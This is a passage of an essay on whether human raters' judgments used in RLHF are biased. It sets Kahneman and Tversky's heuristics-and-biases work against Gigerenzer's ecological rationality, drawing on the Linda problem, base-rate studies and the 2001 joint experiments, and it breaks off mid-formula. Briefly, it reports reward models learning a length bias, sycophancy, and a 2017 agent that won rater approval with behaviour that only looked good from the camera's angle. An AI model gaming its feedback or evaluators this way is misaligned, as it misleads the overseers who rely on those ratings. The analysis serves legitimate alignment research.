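# Ecological Rationality, Heuristics and Biases, and Human Judgment as a Target for AI Alignment

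## How human judgments train AI, and two views of how good they are

Developers train and supervise AI systems partly with human judgments. People compare a system's outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they pick. Psychologists have argued for decades about how good human judgments are. The heuristics-and-biases program, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s, studies systematic errors in people's judgments. The ecological rationality program, which Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues began in the 1990s, holds that many of these supposed errors are sensible in the conditions where people normally make judgments, and that researchers have often evaluated them by the wrong standard. Anyone who trains a model on human judgments takes some position in this dispute, even if they don't choose one deliberately.

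Suppose someone asks a chatbot why their bread did not rise. One answer blames old yeast in two sentences. The other runs to four paragraphs and also covers cold kitchens, salt and kneading. A rater, meaning a person whose judgments of AI outputs serve as training data, picks the longer answer. This choice could have any of three explanations, and the rater's click would look the same in each case. It could be a mistake, which the rater would admit after rereading both answers. The rater could have had forty more pairs to get through and used length as a rough sign of quality. That would be a heuristic, a rule of judgment that ignores part of the available information, and perhaps a sensible one. Or the rater may just like fuller answers.

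### From a click to a trained model

The standard way to train on such clicks is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. First, a language model produces pairs of answers to the same questions, and raters mark the better answer in each pair. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices by scoring individual answers. Finally, the language model produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a general form of RLHF in which these steps repeat, with new comparisons drawn from the improved model's outputs.

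One reason to train AI on comparisons rather than expert-written answers is that judging an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*). A comparison also provides information about how two answers differ.

To fit the reward model, the developer has to assume something about how a rater's values turn into clicks. The usual assumption is that each answer has some value r to the rater, and that the probability of picking A over B is

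P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Here β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably raters pick the option they value more. Suppose a rater values A more than B by 1 unit. The rater picks A 73% of the time with β = 1 and 62% of the time with β = 0.5. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at large β the rater almost always picks A. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that the formula follows if the rater perceives each answer's value plus a random disturbance from a Gumbel distribution, then picks whichever answer looks better at that moment. Training the reward model then means finding the values of r that make the recorded choices most probable.

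Most work sets β to 1. Raters' choices alone can't determine β, because the formula uses only the product of β and the difference in value. A difference of 1 with β = 0.5 gives the same 62% chance of choosing the better option as a difference of 0.5 with β = 1, so a careless rater with a strong preference can produce the same pattern of choices as a careful rater with a weak one. To tell them apart, the developer needs calibration questions for which the values are already known.

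The more serious limitation is that all error in this model is random. Suppose the short bread answer is better by 0.5. A rater with β = 1 will pick the long one 38% of the time, and a sloppier rater with β = 0.5 will pick it 44% of the time. For any β above zero, raters pick the long answer less than half the time, so with enough comparisons the reward model ranks the two correctly. Now suppose that raters with β = 1 also add a bonus of 1 to whichever answer is longer. They will pick the long answer 62% of the time, the reward model will score it 0.5 higher than the short one, and collecting ten times as many comparisons will only make that wrong result more precise. Some developers add a term to the formula for raters clicking at random in 10% of cases, but this doesn't correct for the length bonus, because random clicks favor neither answer.

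Statistics on the clicks can't show whether the bonus for longer answers is an error, because the clicks record only the combined effect of everything that influenced the rater. If raters really do want longer answers, the bonus belongs in r and the reward model has learned what it should. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a norm, so calling the bonus a bias requires a standard, from outside the click data, for whether the raters' judgment is right or wrong.

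Agreement among raters gives some information about noise but very little about bias, because raters who all judged by length would agree perfectly. Kaufmann and colleagues report that raters in one well-known project agreed with each other about 73% of the time, even after the developers had screened them. For comparison, two raters who each follow the formula with β = 1 and a value difference of 1 would agree 61% of the time.

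### Target or evidence

One could treat a rater's choice between AI outputs as evidence about whether an answer is true, or about what the person asking needed. The choice could then be wrong, just as a radiologist's reading of an X-ray can be wrong about the bone. Or one could treat the choice as the target, so that a system succeeds to the degree that raters pick its outputs and nothing outside the ratings can show that they are wrong.

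RLHF does not fit cleanly into either of the two. In the choice model, clicks are noisy evidence about r. But r is only the function that best explains the clicks, and the last step of training pursues it as the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. They also mention a 2017 failure in which an agent earned approval by learning a behavior that looked good only from the raters' camera angle, and that presumably no rater wanted.

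In addition, r may not exist before the question is asked. Psychological studies that the survey cites find that people often construct a preference while being asked about it, so the wording and order of the questions partly determine the answer. When that happens, there is no earlier preference for the click to measure, even imperfectly.

Developers can avoid using raters where a program can check the output, for example by running code against tests. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce reliance on human judgment, with the limitation that an incomplete checker may accept outputs that fail the intended task. Raters are still needed for many judgments that no program can check, such as whether four paragraphs about bread were more helpful than two sentences.

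### Two views of human judgment

Both psychological programs draw on Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s attacked the assumption in economics that a decision maker knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the best. Simon wanted a theory of rational behavior that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an idea that became known as bounded rationality. One of his proposals was satisficing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry defines as going through the options until one meets a preset threshold. He also compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the mind with its limits and the other is the structure of the environment. In a passage quoted in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*, Simon and Allen Newell say that a theory describing only one blade cannot predict what people will do. For the bread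 rater, the first blade includes patience and knowledge of baking, while the second includes the pay per item, the screen, and the mix of answers to be rated.

Kahneman and Tversky's program worked mostly on the first blade. They posed problems with calculable answers and compared people's responses with those answers. In their taxi problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. People are asked how probable it is that the cab was Blue. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 Blue ones and 17 of the 85 Green ones Blue, so the probability is 12 in 29, or about 41%. The most common response was 80%, the witness's reliability, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people neglect base rates. They and others collected many similar results, including the Linda problem,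 in which most people judge a combination of two things more probable than one of the two alone. Some findings in the wider literature on cognitive biases have since failed to replicate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the program's core effects as entrenched in cognitive psychology. Kahneman and Tversky granted that heuristics usually work. If their account holds for raters, though, part of the error in RLHF data is systematic, and the choice model does not account for it.

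Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to how birds feed. Where insects sit on plants and few of them fly, a bird that picks them off the leaves eats better than one that hunts in the air, but elsewhere the bird that hunts in the air may eat better. So researchers in this program ask where a rule works, and they specify the rule exactly enough to test it. For example, "longer is better" should work well for judging answers by people who write more when they know more, but badly for judging padded answers. Both this program and the heuristics and biases program accept that heuristics are biased, in that they lean in a particular direction whatever the facts, but they disagree about whether this is a sign of irrationality.

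In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) argues that the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning. He rejects Kahneman and Tversky's view that the dispute is mostly about words, as well as some philosophers' description of it as one side calling the glass of human rationality half empty and the other half full. Gigerenzer writes openly as a participant, but he seems right on this point, at least for AI training. Two developers could agree on every fact about how raters respond to length and still disagree about whether to remove the length bonus.

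Gigerenzer's main argument rests on a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. A small world is a situation in which all possible states and consequences are known. Roulette is one, and so is a slot machine with undisclosed odds, since the player knows what can happen. Under uncertainty, by contrast, nobody can list everything that might happen, as when a company launches a new kind of product. Chess poses a different problem, because its rules are complete but no one can compute the best move. Savage thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory of maximizing expected utility outside small worlds. On Gigerenzer's reading, the heuristics-and-biases program applied a standard that is valid in small worlds everywhere, and so treated heuristics as second-best by definition. *Mind, rationality, and cognition* adds that this also misreads Simon, who studied how people decide when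 the conditions for optimizing do not hold.

Some rating of AI outputs is close to a small-world task. An arithmetic answer is right or wrong, and a rater who prefers the wrong one because it sounds confident has made an error by anyone's standard. The bread question is different because the value of the answer depends on who is asking, what they already tried and what they will do next, none of which the rater can list. Automatic checking works best on small-world tasks, so as developers move those tasks to programs, the remaining human ratings should increasingly come from tasks where the ecological critique is strongest. The raters' heuristics may still be poor on those tasks. A padded answer wastes the reader's time even if nobody can calculate the ideal length, and someone still has to show that a given rule works on the answers raters see.

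### Google DeepMind's position

The 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues on Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from advanced AI includes a short passage on rater bias. RLHF optimizes a system to produce what raters endorse, and Shah and colleagues list biases that probably affect raters, including giving extra weight to whatever comes first or last, a tendency to agree, risk aversion, short-sightedness, and egocentric bias. Egocentric bias could lead raters to favor answers that match their own beliefs, and the paper suggests it as a source of sycophancy, in which some models tell users what they want to hear. Shah and colleagues expect new biases to matter as AI improves and the rating task gets harder.

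Their main example is length, because reward models have a documented tendency to score longer answers higher. They give several possible explanations. Raters may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be longer, while the reward model learns to score length instead. Raters may also have a baseline preference for longer answers. Or tired and unmotivated raters may fall back on "longer is better", which would strengthen the correlation between length and ratings that the reward model then relies on. Under the first explanation, the error is entirely in the reward model, so correcting the raters would not address it.

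Shah and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman for the general claim that heuristics lead people astray, and the passage does not mention Gigerenzer's side of the dispute. They consider a judgment faulty if the person would not endorse it "upon deeper reflection", which is a different norm from the one in the taxi problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they apply this norm to oversight, which should aim for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect.

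This standard is attractive because it leaves the final decision to the people whose judgment is in question. It is hard to apply because nobody has unlimited ability to reflect, so a developer has to guess what a person with that ability would conclude. The conclusion also depends on what the person reflects on. If the bread rater sees both answers again, with plenty of time, the rater may well switch to the short one. But if asked about going by length in general, the same rater may say it was not a bad way to get through a long shift. That second question is about a rule for making many judgments rather than about a single judgment, and the ecological program's argument is mostly about rules.

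Shah and colleagues suggest that developers can try to avoid situations in which bias is extreme, or can correct for the bias by "inverting" a model of human behavior. This means working backwards from what people did to what they wanted.

### Four responses to a doubtful judgment

It helps to split these remedies up a little further, and to add one that the passage leaves out.

A developer can *model* the judgment by keeping it in the data and interpreting it through an explicit account of how people get from what they want to what they do. If raters add 1 for length, and the developer knows this, subtracting 1 ranks the short bread answer first again. The hard part is knowing how much to subtract. The ambitious version is to learn people's biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), which Shah and colleagues cite, found that learning the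 biases brought some benefit, but the neural network this required lost more accuracy than it gained, compared with an exact but slightly wrong model of human rationality.

Here, *correcting* a judgment means discounting or discarding it because it looks biased, without necessarily having a full account of how the rater reached it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes estimating how rational a rater is likely to be on each comparison and weighting the comparison accordingly, partly because heuristics are thought to trade accuracy for speed. Gigerenzer and his colleagues dispute that heuristics always make this trade, and report cases in which a simple rule predicted better than a complex one. If raters used such a rule, discounting their judgments would discard good information.

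The developer can also *change the task* instead of the rater. For the bread question, this might mean cutting both answers to the same length, or asking separately whether the diagnosis is right. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which no rater could check. A second AI, trained to find flaws, points to a few lines, and the rater only has to decide whether those lines are a problem.

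Finally, one can *defer*, which means acting on the judgment despite the doubt. The question is most pressing when the judgment comes from an overseer, a person who reviews, approves or stops an AI system's actions while it is in use. Suppose an overseer halts an agent while it is reorganizing a company's files. The overseer is acting only on a hunch, and the agent has good reason to think the hunch is wrong. An agent that defers stops anyway. The overseer may have noticed something the agent can't see, and an agent that stopped only when it agreed would carry on even when its own judgment was wrong.

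## Deciding what counts as an error of judgment

A developer who wants to correct raters' errors, or to design a task that prevents them, first has to decide which choices are errors. Psychologists who call a judgment biased usually set a task, choose a norm that supplies the right answer, measure the gap between that answer and what people say, and explain the gap by a mental process. Kahneman and Tversky compared the result to a visual illusion in which two lines look unequal but a ruler shows that they are the same length. The norm is the equivalent of the ruler, but while nobody disputes the ruler, much of the argument between the two programs is about whether Kahneman and Tversky chose the right norm.

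### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, published in 1983, describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then judge whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

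The norm here is the conjunction rule of probability theory, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). If 5 out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most 5 can be feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer (1991) reports in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that 85% of Tversky and Kahneman's 142 participants chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

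Gigerenzer accepts that people give this answer but objects to the norm and to the explanation. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) argues that practicing statisticians look at the content of a problem before building a model to suit it, whereas Kahneman and Tversky started with a convenient rule and filled in the content afterward. As a result, one can mark answers to the Linda problem without reading the description of Linda. He also calls "representativeness" a mere label. Researchers can cite representativeness when people ignore base rates and anchoring (sticking too close to the number one starts from) when people give them too much weight. Unless someone specifies beforehand when each heuristic will operate, no result could count against the account.

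### What people think the question means

"Probable" has several ordinary meanings, including "plausible" and "supported by the evidence", and the feminist bank teller is a reasonable choice under either of those. People also tend to assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant, a principle of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described. If the question were about mathematical probability, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, because the conjunction rule gives the same answer for any description. So participants have some reason to think the experimenter is using "probable" in another sense.

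Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, tested this on 18 students in Munich. The students answered the Linda problem in German, then explained it to an imaginary non-native speaker who did not know the word for "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. Fifteen students had violated the conjunction rule, and 12 of those gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample was small, and the students paraphrased the word after answering, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than how they first understood the question.

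Hertwig and Gigerenzer's second experiment avoids that problem. Students first rated how typical Linda was of each group, which gave them a use for the description, and then ranked the options by probability. Violations fell from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, violations fell from 82% to 27%, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer say they cannot explain why thinking aloud made the drop so much larger.

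Tversky and Kahneman had already tried to rule out misreadings. When they asked which event people would bet on for a hypothetical $10, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. This question avoids the word "probable", but some people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, and for them the bet is sensible. Otherwise it looks like a bad bet, since the plain bank teller bet pays whenever the other one does. In another version the option read "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated it less probable than the feminist bank teller. That version kept the word "probable", so neither version rules out both misreadings.

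A problem with dice comes closer. A die has four green faces and two red ones, and someone will roll it 20 times. Participants win $25 if the sequence they pick appears on successive rolls:

1. RGRRR
2. GRGRRR

The first sequence is contained in the second, so it must appear whenever the second does. Yet about 65% of participants in one group and 62% in another preferred the second sequence to the first and to a third option. Hertwig and Gigerenzer suggest that participants may have bet on the number of reds and greens rather than their order, which would make the second option the most likely. This explanation seems strained, because the instructions asked for a sequence on successive rolls. More plausibly, misreading accounts for a good part of the Linda result, and people also make some real errors about conjunctions.

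### One Linda or a hundred

Gigerenzer's other objection to the norm comes from a dispute within statistics. Frequentists define probability as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so for them the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning, and nobody can get it wrong. Gigerenzer points out that this school has dominated statistics departments, and that Kahneman and Tversky imposed a rival view on their participants as though it were undisputed.

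Kahneman and Tversky called this "normative agnosticism". They noted that most people will agree a person is more likely to die within a year than within a week, which is the conjunction rule applied to a single case. Gigerenzer answered that people who follow the rule in some cases need not follow it in all. If the person is close to death, a sensible listener asked which is more likely will take the choice to be between next week and the rest of the year, and will say next week.

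The wording of the Linda problem affects people's answers, whatever view of probability one takes. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler asked how many out of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Violations of the conjunction rule fell from 83% or more with the single-case question to about 20% with his. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found 0 violations out of 20 in one experiment and 3 out of 23 in another.

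The two sides explain the drop in violations differently. Tversky and Kahneman, who first reported the effect of frequency wording, said that mentioning a number of people helps participants picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer said that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning, while "probable" has several. To test these explanations, they described only Linda, without giving a number of women, but still asked "how many", and violations stayed low, at 16%. When they instead described a group of 200 women from which Linda had been picked at random and asked for probabilities, violations rose to 67%. These results favor Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, though they also estimate that nearly half of the usual drop comes from asking people to estimate numbers rather than rank the options.

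### The 1996 reply

In a 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that people still judge by resemblance when asked about frequencies, but that someone who estimates the sizes of both a group and its subset can notice that one contains the other and adjust. To remove that hint, they asked some students how many women like Linda were bank tellers, and others how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The second question produced a significantly higher average estimate. When the same students answered both questions, most put the number of feminist bank tellers no higher than the number of bank tellers.

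Gigerenzer replied that nobody in the split experiment had contradicted themselves, since nobody gave both estimates and he takes the conjunction rule to be about consistency within one person. Kahneman and Tversky cared more about the process behind each estimate, which is easier to study when people can't check one answer against another.

Ralph Hertwig then found a different problem with the experiment, which is that "and" can mean a union. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is not inviting only the people who are both. He repeated the study in Munich, asking students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fit each description. On average, they estimated that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". About 30% of the students who read the "and" version asked the experimenter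 whether it meant both or either.

### The joint experiments of 2001

Kahneman agreed that "and" can be ambiguous but doubted that this had misled his participants. He and Hertwig decided to run experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports this "adversarial collaboration". Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as a union, and predicted that the conjunction effect would disappear. Kahneman predicted that it would remain. He also expected it with "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and". Both expected a wording with "who are" to remove the effect.

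Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a group. They did the same for James, a man from a bohemian family who dropped out of college and traveled to Asia to learn crafts. His groups were artists and Republicans. No participant saw both a single group and a conjunction that included it. The experiments also varied the number of filler items, the other groups that participants estimated alongside the one of interest.

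Experiment 1 had about 108 Ohio State University students per group. It used one filler, which was high school teachers for Linda and the unemployed for James. Hertwig designed Experiment 2, which had no fillers and about 96 Ohio State students per group. Kahneman designed Experiment 3, in which about 40 Berkeley students per group ranked the target group and five fillers from most to least frequent before estimating each one.

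| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no filler | Experiment 3: five fillers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Linda** | | | |
| Feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9* | 30.4* | 26.4* |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2* | 21.8 | 22.8* |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6* | 23.1 | – |
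| Feminists who are bank tellers | 27.6 | – | – |
| Feminist bank tellers | 32.3* | – | – |
| **James** | | | |
| Artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| Republicans and artists | 33.1 | 42.7* | 22.9* |
| Republicans and are artists | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4* |
| Republicans who are artists | 26.5 | 24.0 | – |
| Artists who are Republicans | 29.5 | – | – |
| Republican artists | 26.0 | – | – |

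An asterisk marks a conjunction effect, meaning an estimate significantly higher than the one for bank tellers or Republicans alone.

In Experiment 1, the effect appeared for Linda with "and are", as Kahneman had predicted, and also with "who are", where neither he nor Hertwig had expected it. It did not appear for James. Experiment 2 matched Hertwig's prediction for both characters. In Experiment 3, the effect returned with "and are", again for both. Nobody had predicted that "and" and "and are" would give the same results with fillers but different results without them.

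Kahneman called the result of Experiment 2 a complete surprise. He suggested that a filler prompts people to compare the two groups by resemblance, but that people who see only one item read more carefully and notice what "and are" implies. He thought the other two experiments conclusively ruled out the ambiguity explanation. To test his own explanation, he proposed repeating Experiment 2 with distracted participants, which should restore the effect.

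Hertwig found that between Experiments 2 and 3, the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly changed, from 21.8 to 22.8, while the estimate for bank tellers alone fell from 21.4 to 14.3. The effect reappeared because the fillers had lowered the second estimate, and he concluded that a researcher could make the effect appear or disappear by choosing fillers. Some of the drop could have another cause, since the participants came from different universities, but the same pattern appears for James.

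Hertwig still thought that ambiguity explained Experiment 2. A rough calculation shows how much misreading that would take. Anyone who reads "bank tellers and feminists" as a union should give at least the figure for feminists, 47.7, and at most the sum of both groups, 69.1. If everyone else answered like the "and are" group, between 18% and 33% of participants must have misread the phrase to bring the average up to 30.4. That is believable, given how many people asked about it in Munich. For James, the same calculation gives between 51% and 90%, even though the word and the experiment were the same. Some participants probably did read "and" as a union, but something else about James must have mattered too.

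In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) registered their predictions and then repeated the no-filler design online with 1,032 people. For Linda, the average estimate was 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 with "and" and 19.6 with "and are". So the effect persisted with Hertwig's wording in the same setting where it had disappeared in 2001. For James there was no effect, with average estimates of 18.4 for Republicans, 15.2 with "and" and 15.6 with "and are". The entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this study as the only replication and records the outcome as mixed.

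The replication is evidence against ambiguity as the main explanation for the Linda result. Chandrashekar and colleagues also read it as support for representativeness. They explain the missing effect for James by saying that he resembles an artist less than Linda resembles a feminist, and people did estimate fewer artists among men like James (36) than feminists among women like Linda (58). But they offered this explanation after the result, a practice Gigerenzer had criticized.

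They also found an inconsistency that does not involve the word "and" or any description of a person. On one page, participants estimated what percentage of Americans, of American women and of American men are bank tellers. Their average estimates were 8.6% for all Americans, 21.5% for women and 9.9% for men. The figure for all Americans should lie between the other two, at about 15.7%, but it was below both.

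### Base rates and random sampling

The argument over base rates follows the same pattern. In Kahneman and Tversky's engineer–lawyer task, one group of participants was told that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They read a few descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. A second group did the same task but was told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The two groups gave nearly the same answers, and Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people had largely ignored the proportions.

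Bayes' theorem, the norm in this task, requires those proportions only if someone really did draw the descriptions at random, and Kahneman and Tversky had made them up. Participants might have suspected this, because people who guess a stranger's profession, on a television quiz for example, are rarely guessing about a random draw. Gigerenzer and two colleagues therefore had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and their judgments came closer to the Bayesian answers than to base-rate neglect. Gigerenzer said the neglect had disappeared. It appeared again among participants who only read that the draw was random, as in the original study, though less strongly than Kahneman and Tversky had found. The experiment shows that people use base rates more when they can see why the base rates apply. Restating such problems as counts of people also helps and has become a teaching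 method, although Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that asking for frequencies does not always prevent base-rate neglect.

### Framing as information

Tversky and Kahneman's norm for framing is that logically equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. A patient violates this norm by accepting an operation when told that 90 out of 100 people survive it, but refusing it when told that 10 out of 100 die.

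The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie object that the two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give the listener different information, because the speaker chose which one to use. People are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A listener who hears "half empty" can correctly guess that someone has been drinking from it, which the amount of water alone would not show. A surgeon who mentions the deaths may be hinting that the risk is high for an operation of this kind. Gigerenzer says the literature on biases rarely mentions this work, and he describes attention to framing as an ability to read between the lines.

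This defense depends on how the speaker chose the words. When an experiment assigns the frames at random, the wording carries no such hint, and a participant who looks for one will go wrong, although the habit may serve that person well elsewhere. Sher and McKenzie show that a response to framing may be sensible, but researchers still have to check whether speakers in a given setting choose their words informatively.

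### Consistency and accuracy

The norms in these examples are mostly coherence norms, which require a person's judgments to be consistent with each other. Accuracy norms instead require judgments to match the world. *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) discusses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that researchers' conclusions about human competence depend on which kind of norm they use.

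Beliefs can be consistent without being accurate. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are consistent, but similar ones in the South African government contributed to a delay in treatment that led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 99.9%, and the chance that it doesn't at 1%, is inconsistent but far closer to the truth.

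Choices can also look inconsistent when they follow a consistent rule. In an example that Arkes and colleagues adapt from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes one if there are two. Adding a second apple reverses his preference between taking an apple and taking nothing, which violates a standard axiom of rational choice. Yet he is following a consistent rule, never to take the last piece, which an observer can't detect without knowing about his manners.

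Defenders of coherence reply that inconsistency costs people money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should be willing to pay a little for each swap, and would end up with the original item and less money. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of this and found 107 articles on such "money pumps", but no case of anyone being exploited this way. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people anything. When they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples, they received ten suggestions and thought one of them deserved a closer look. In that study, people had placed hypothetical bets that violated the conjunction rule.

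This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If only four articles in a thousand looked for costs, the lack of reported costs in the others tells us very little, and Arkes and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for costs is not evidence that there are none. The four exceptions also suggest that inconsistency can have costs. In one of them, a third of choices were reversals at first, and the rate fell below 5% after nine rounds in which a trader exploited them. Inconsistency cost these people money, and they learned to avoid it because the trader kept taking the money. A rater who compares chatbot answers usually gets no such feedback.

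There is little direct evidence on whether coherent judgments are more accurate. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured both coherence and accuracy in academics, almost all of them economists, who answered questions about a screening test for prostate cancer. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero among the 125 participants, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is only one study on one topic, but it is a reason not to assume that consistent judgments are well informed. Tversky and Kahneman likewise wrote in 1974 that "internal consistency is not enough" for judged probabilities to be rational.

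### Do better reasoners accept the norm?

Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed a way to test a norm without first settling the philosophical questions about it. They checked whether people with higher scores on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the answer that experimenters considered correct. If the experimenters were wrong, or if participants reasonably understood the question in another way, there would be no obvious reason to expect this pattern. Stanovich and West found it on many tasks, including the Linda problem. They took this as support for the usual norms, on the principle that people who think harder about a problem and understand it better are more likely to accept the right standard for it. The pattern was missing on some base-rate problems, which by the same argument gives a reason to doubt the norm there.

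The argument is some evidence against Gigerenzer's side, but it has a gap. School and college entrance tests reward people for setting aside the story in a word problem and finding the rule the examiner has in mind. A student who is good at this will choose the plain bank teller, whether or not that answer fits the best reading of the question. Higher scores would then predict agreement with the experimenters even if the experimenters were wrong.

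The philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop doubted that there was much left to argue about. Without the rhetoric, they said, one side claims that people reason badly on many problems and the other that people reason well on many problems, and both can be true. This describes the experiments rather well. Kahneman and Tversky reported the benefit of frequency wording before Gigerenzer took it up, and Gigerenzer says he never claimed that all frequency judgments are accurate. He replies that the philosophers counted errors but took for granted what an error is. If the conjunction rule is the wrong standard for the Linda question, then the 85% of people who violated it did not make an error by doing so.

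Even so, the disagreement has narrowed since the 1990s. In the 2001 paper, Hertwig acknowledged that ambiguity is only one cause of conjunction effects, and Kahneman acknowledged that people had overridden the representativeness heuristic under some experimental conditions. Both agreed that people judge an item differently when they can compare it with others. Arkes and colleagues accept coherence as a standard where it helps people achieve something they want, but not as a universal standard.

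### When there is no answer key

Raters of AI outputs usually get a question like "which answer is better?", and "better" has at least as many meanings as "probable". The rater from the bread example, who picked four paragraphs over two sentences, may have taken "better" to mean "more complete", while the developer meant "more useful to this person". If so, they interpreted the question differently, as in the Munich experiment, and training the rater to resist bias would not fix that. The developer could do what Hertwig and Gigerenzer did and ask raters to put the question in their own words, ideally before they answer it.

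Coherence checks don't need an answer key either. The developer can show a rater the same two answers again with their positions swapped. A rater who picks whichever answer comes first both times has chosen each answer once, so unless the two are equally good, one of the choices was wrong, though the check doesn't show which. A more serious problem is that coherence checks miss the error developers worry about most in this example, a preference for longer answers. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes the swap check and will also never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because ranking answers by length is fully coherent.

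In the joint experiments, the estimate for bank tellers fell by a third when participants had five other groups to think about. A rater's score for an answer may well depend on what else is on the screen, which is a reason for caution in comparing scores from different batches. If one set of raters scores the short answer among poor ones, and another scores the long answer among good ones, a difference between the averages may not reflect any single rater's view. Gigerenzer would say that nobody here has been inconsistent. That is less reassuring for a developer than for the experiment's participants, because a reward model learns from all the raters together and gives each answer a single score, so it can learn a pattern that appears only when different raters' scores are compared.

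For the bread question, the developer could use an outcome as the missing standard, by giving each answer to fifty people with flat loaves and counting how many of their next loaves rise. Many questions have no countable outcome. For those, the developer can explain the suspected error to the rater, ask for the choice again, and treat the original choice as a mistake if the rater takes it back. This is close to the norm of endorsement on reflection that Shah and colleagues proposed, but a rater may give in to the developer as a good student gives in to an examiner. If the rater hears the explanation and still wants the four paragraphs, the developer can overrule the choice, but only by relying on a different view of what makes an answer good.

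## When simple rules of thumb are accurate

When a question has a countable outcome, researchers can evaluate a rule of judgment by how often it gives the right answer. In the 1990s, Gigerenzer and his colleagues wrote heuristics as algorithms and tested them on real data against standard statistical methods. The best known of these algorithms, take-the-best, chooses between two options using a single piece of evidence. It often did about as well as methods that use all the evidence, and in some tests better.

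### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, applied take-the-best to the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who doesn't know can use cues, which are facts that point toward one city or the other. One cue is whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. To find out how good this cue is, take every pair of cities in which exactly one has a team, and count how often that city is the larger one. The result is the cue's validity:

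v = R / (R + W)

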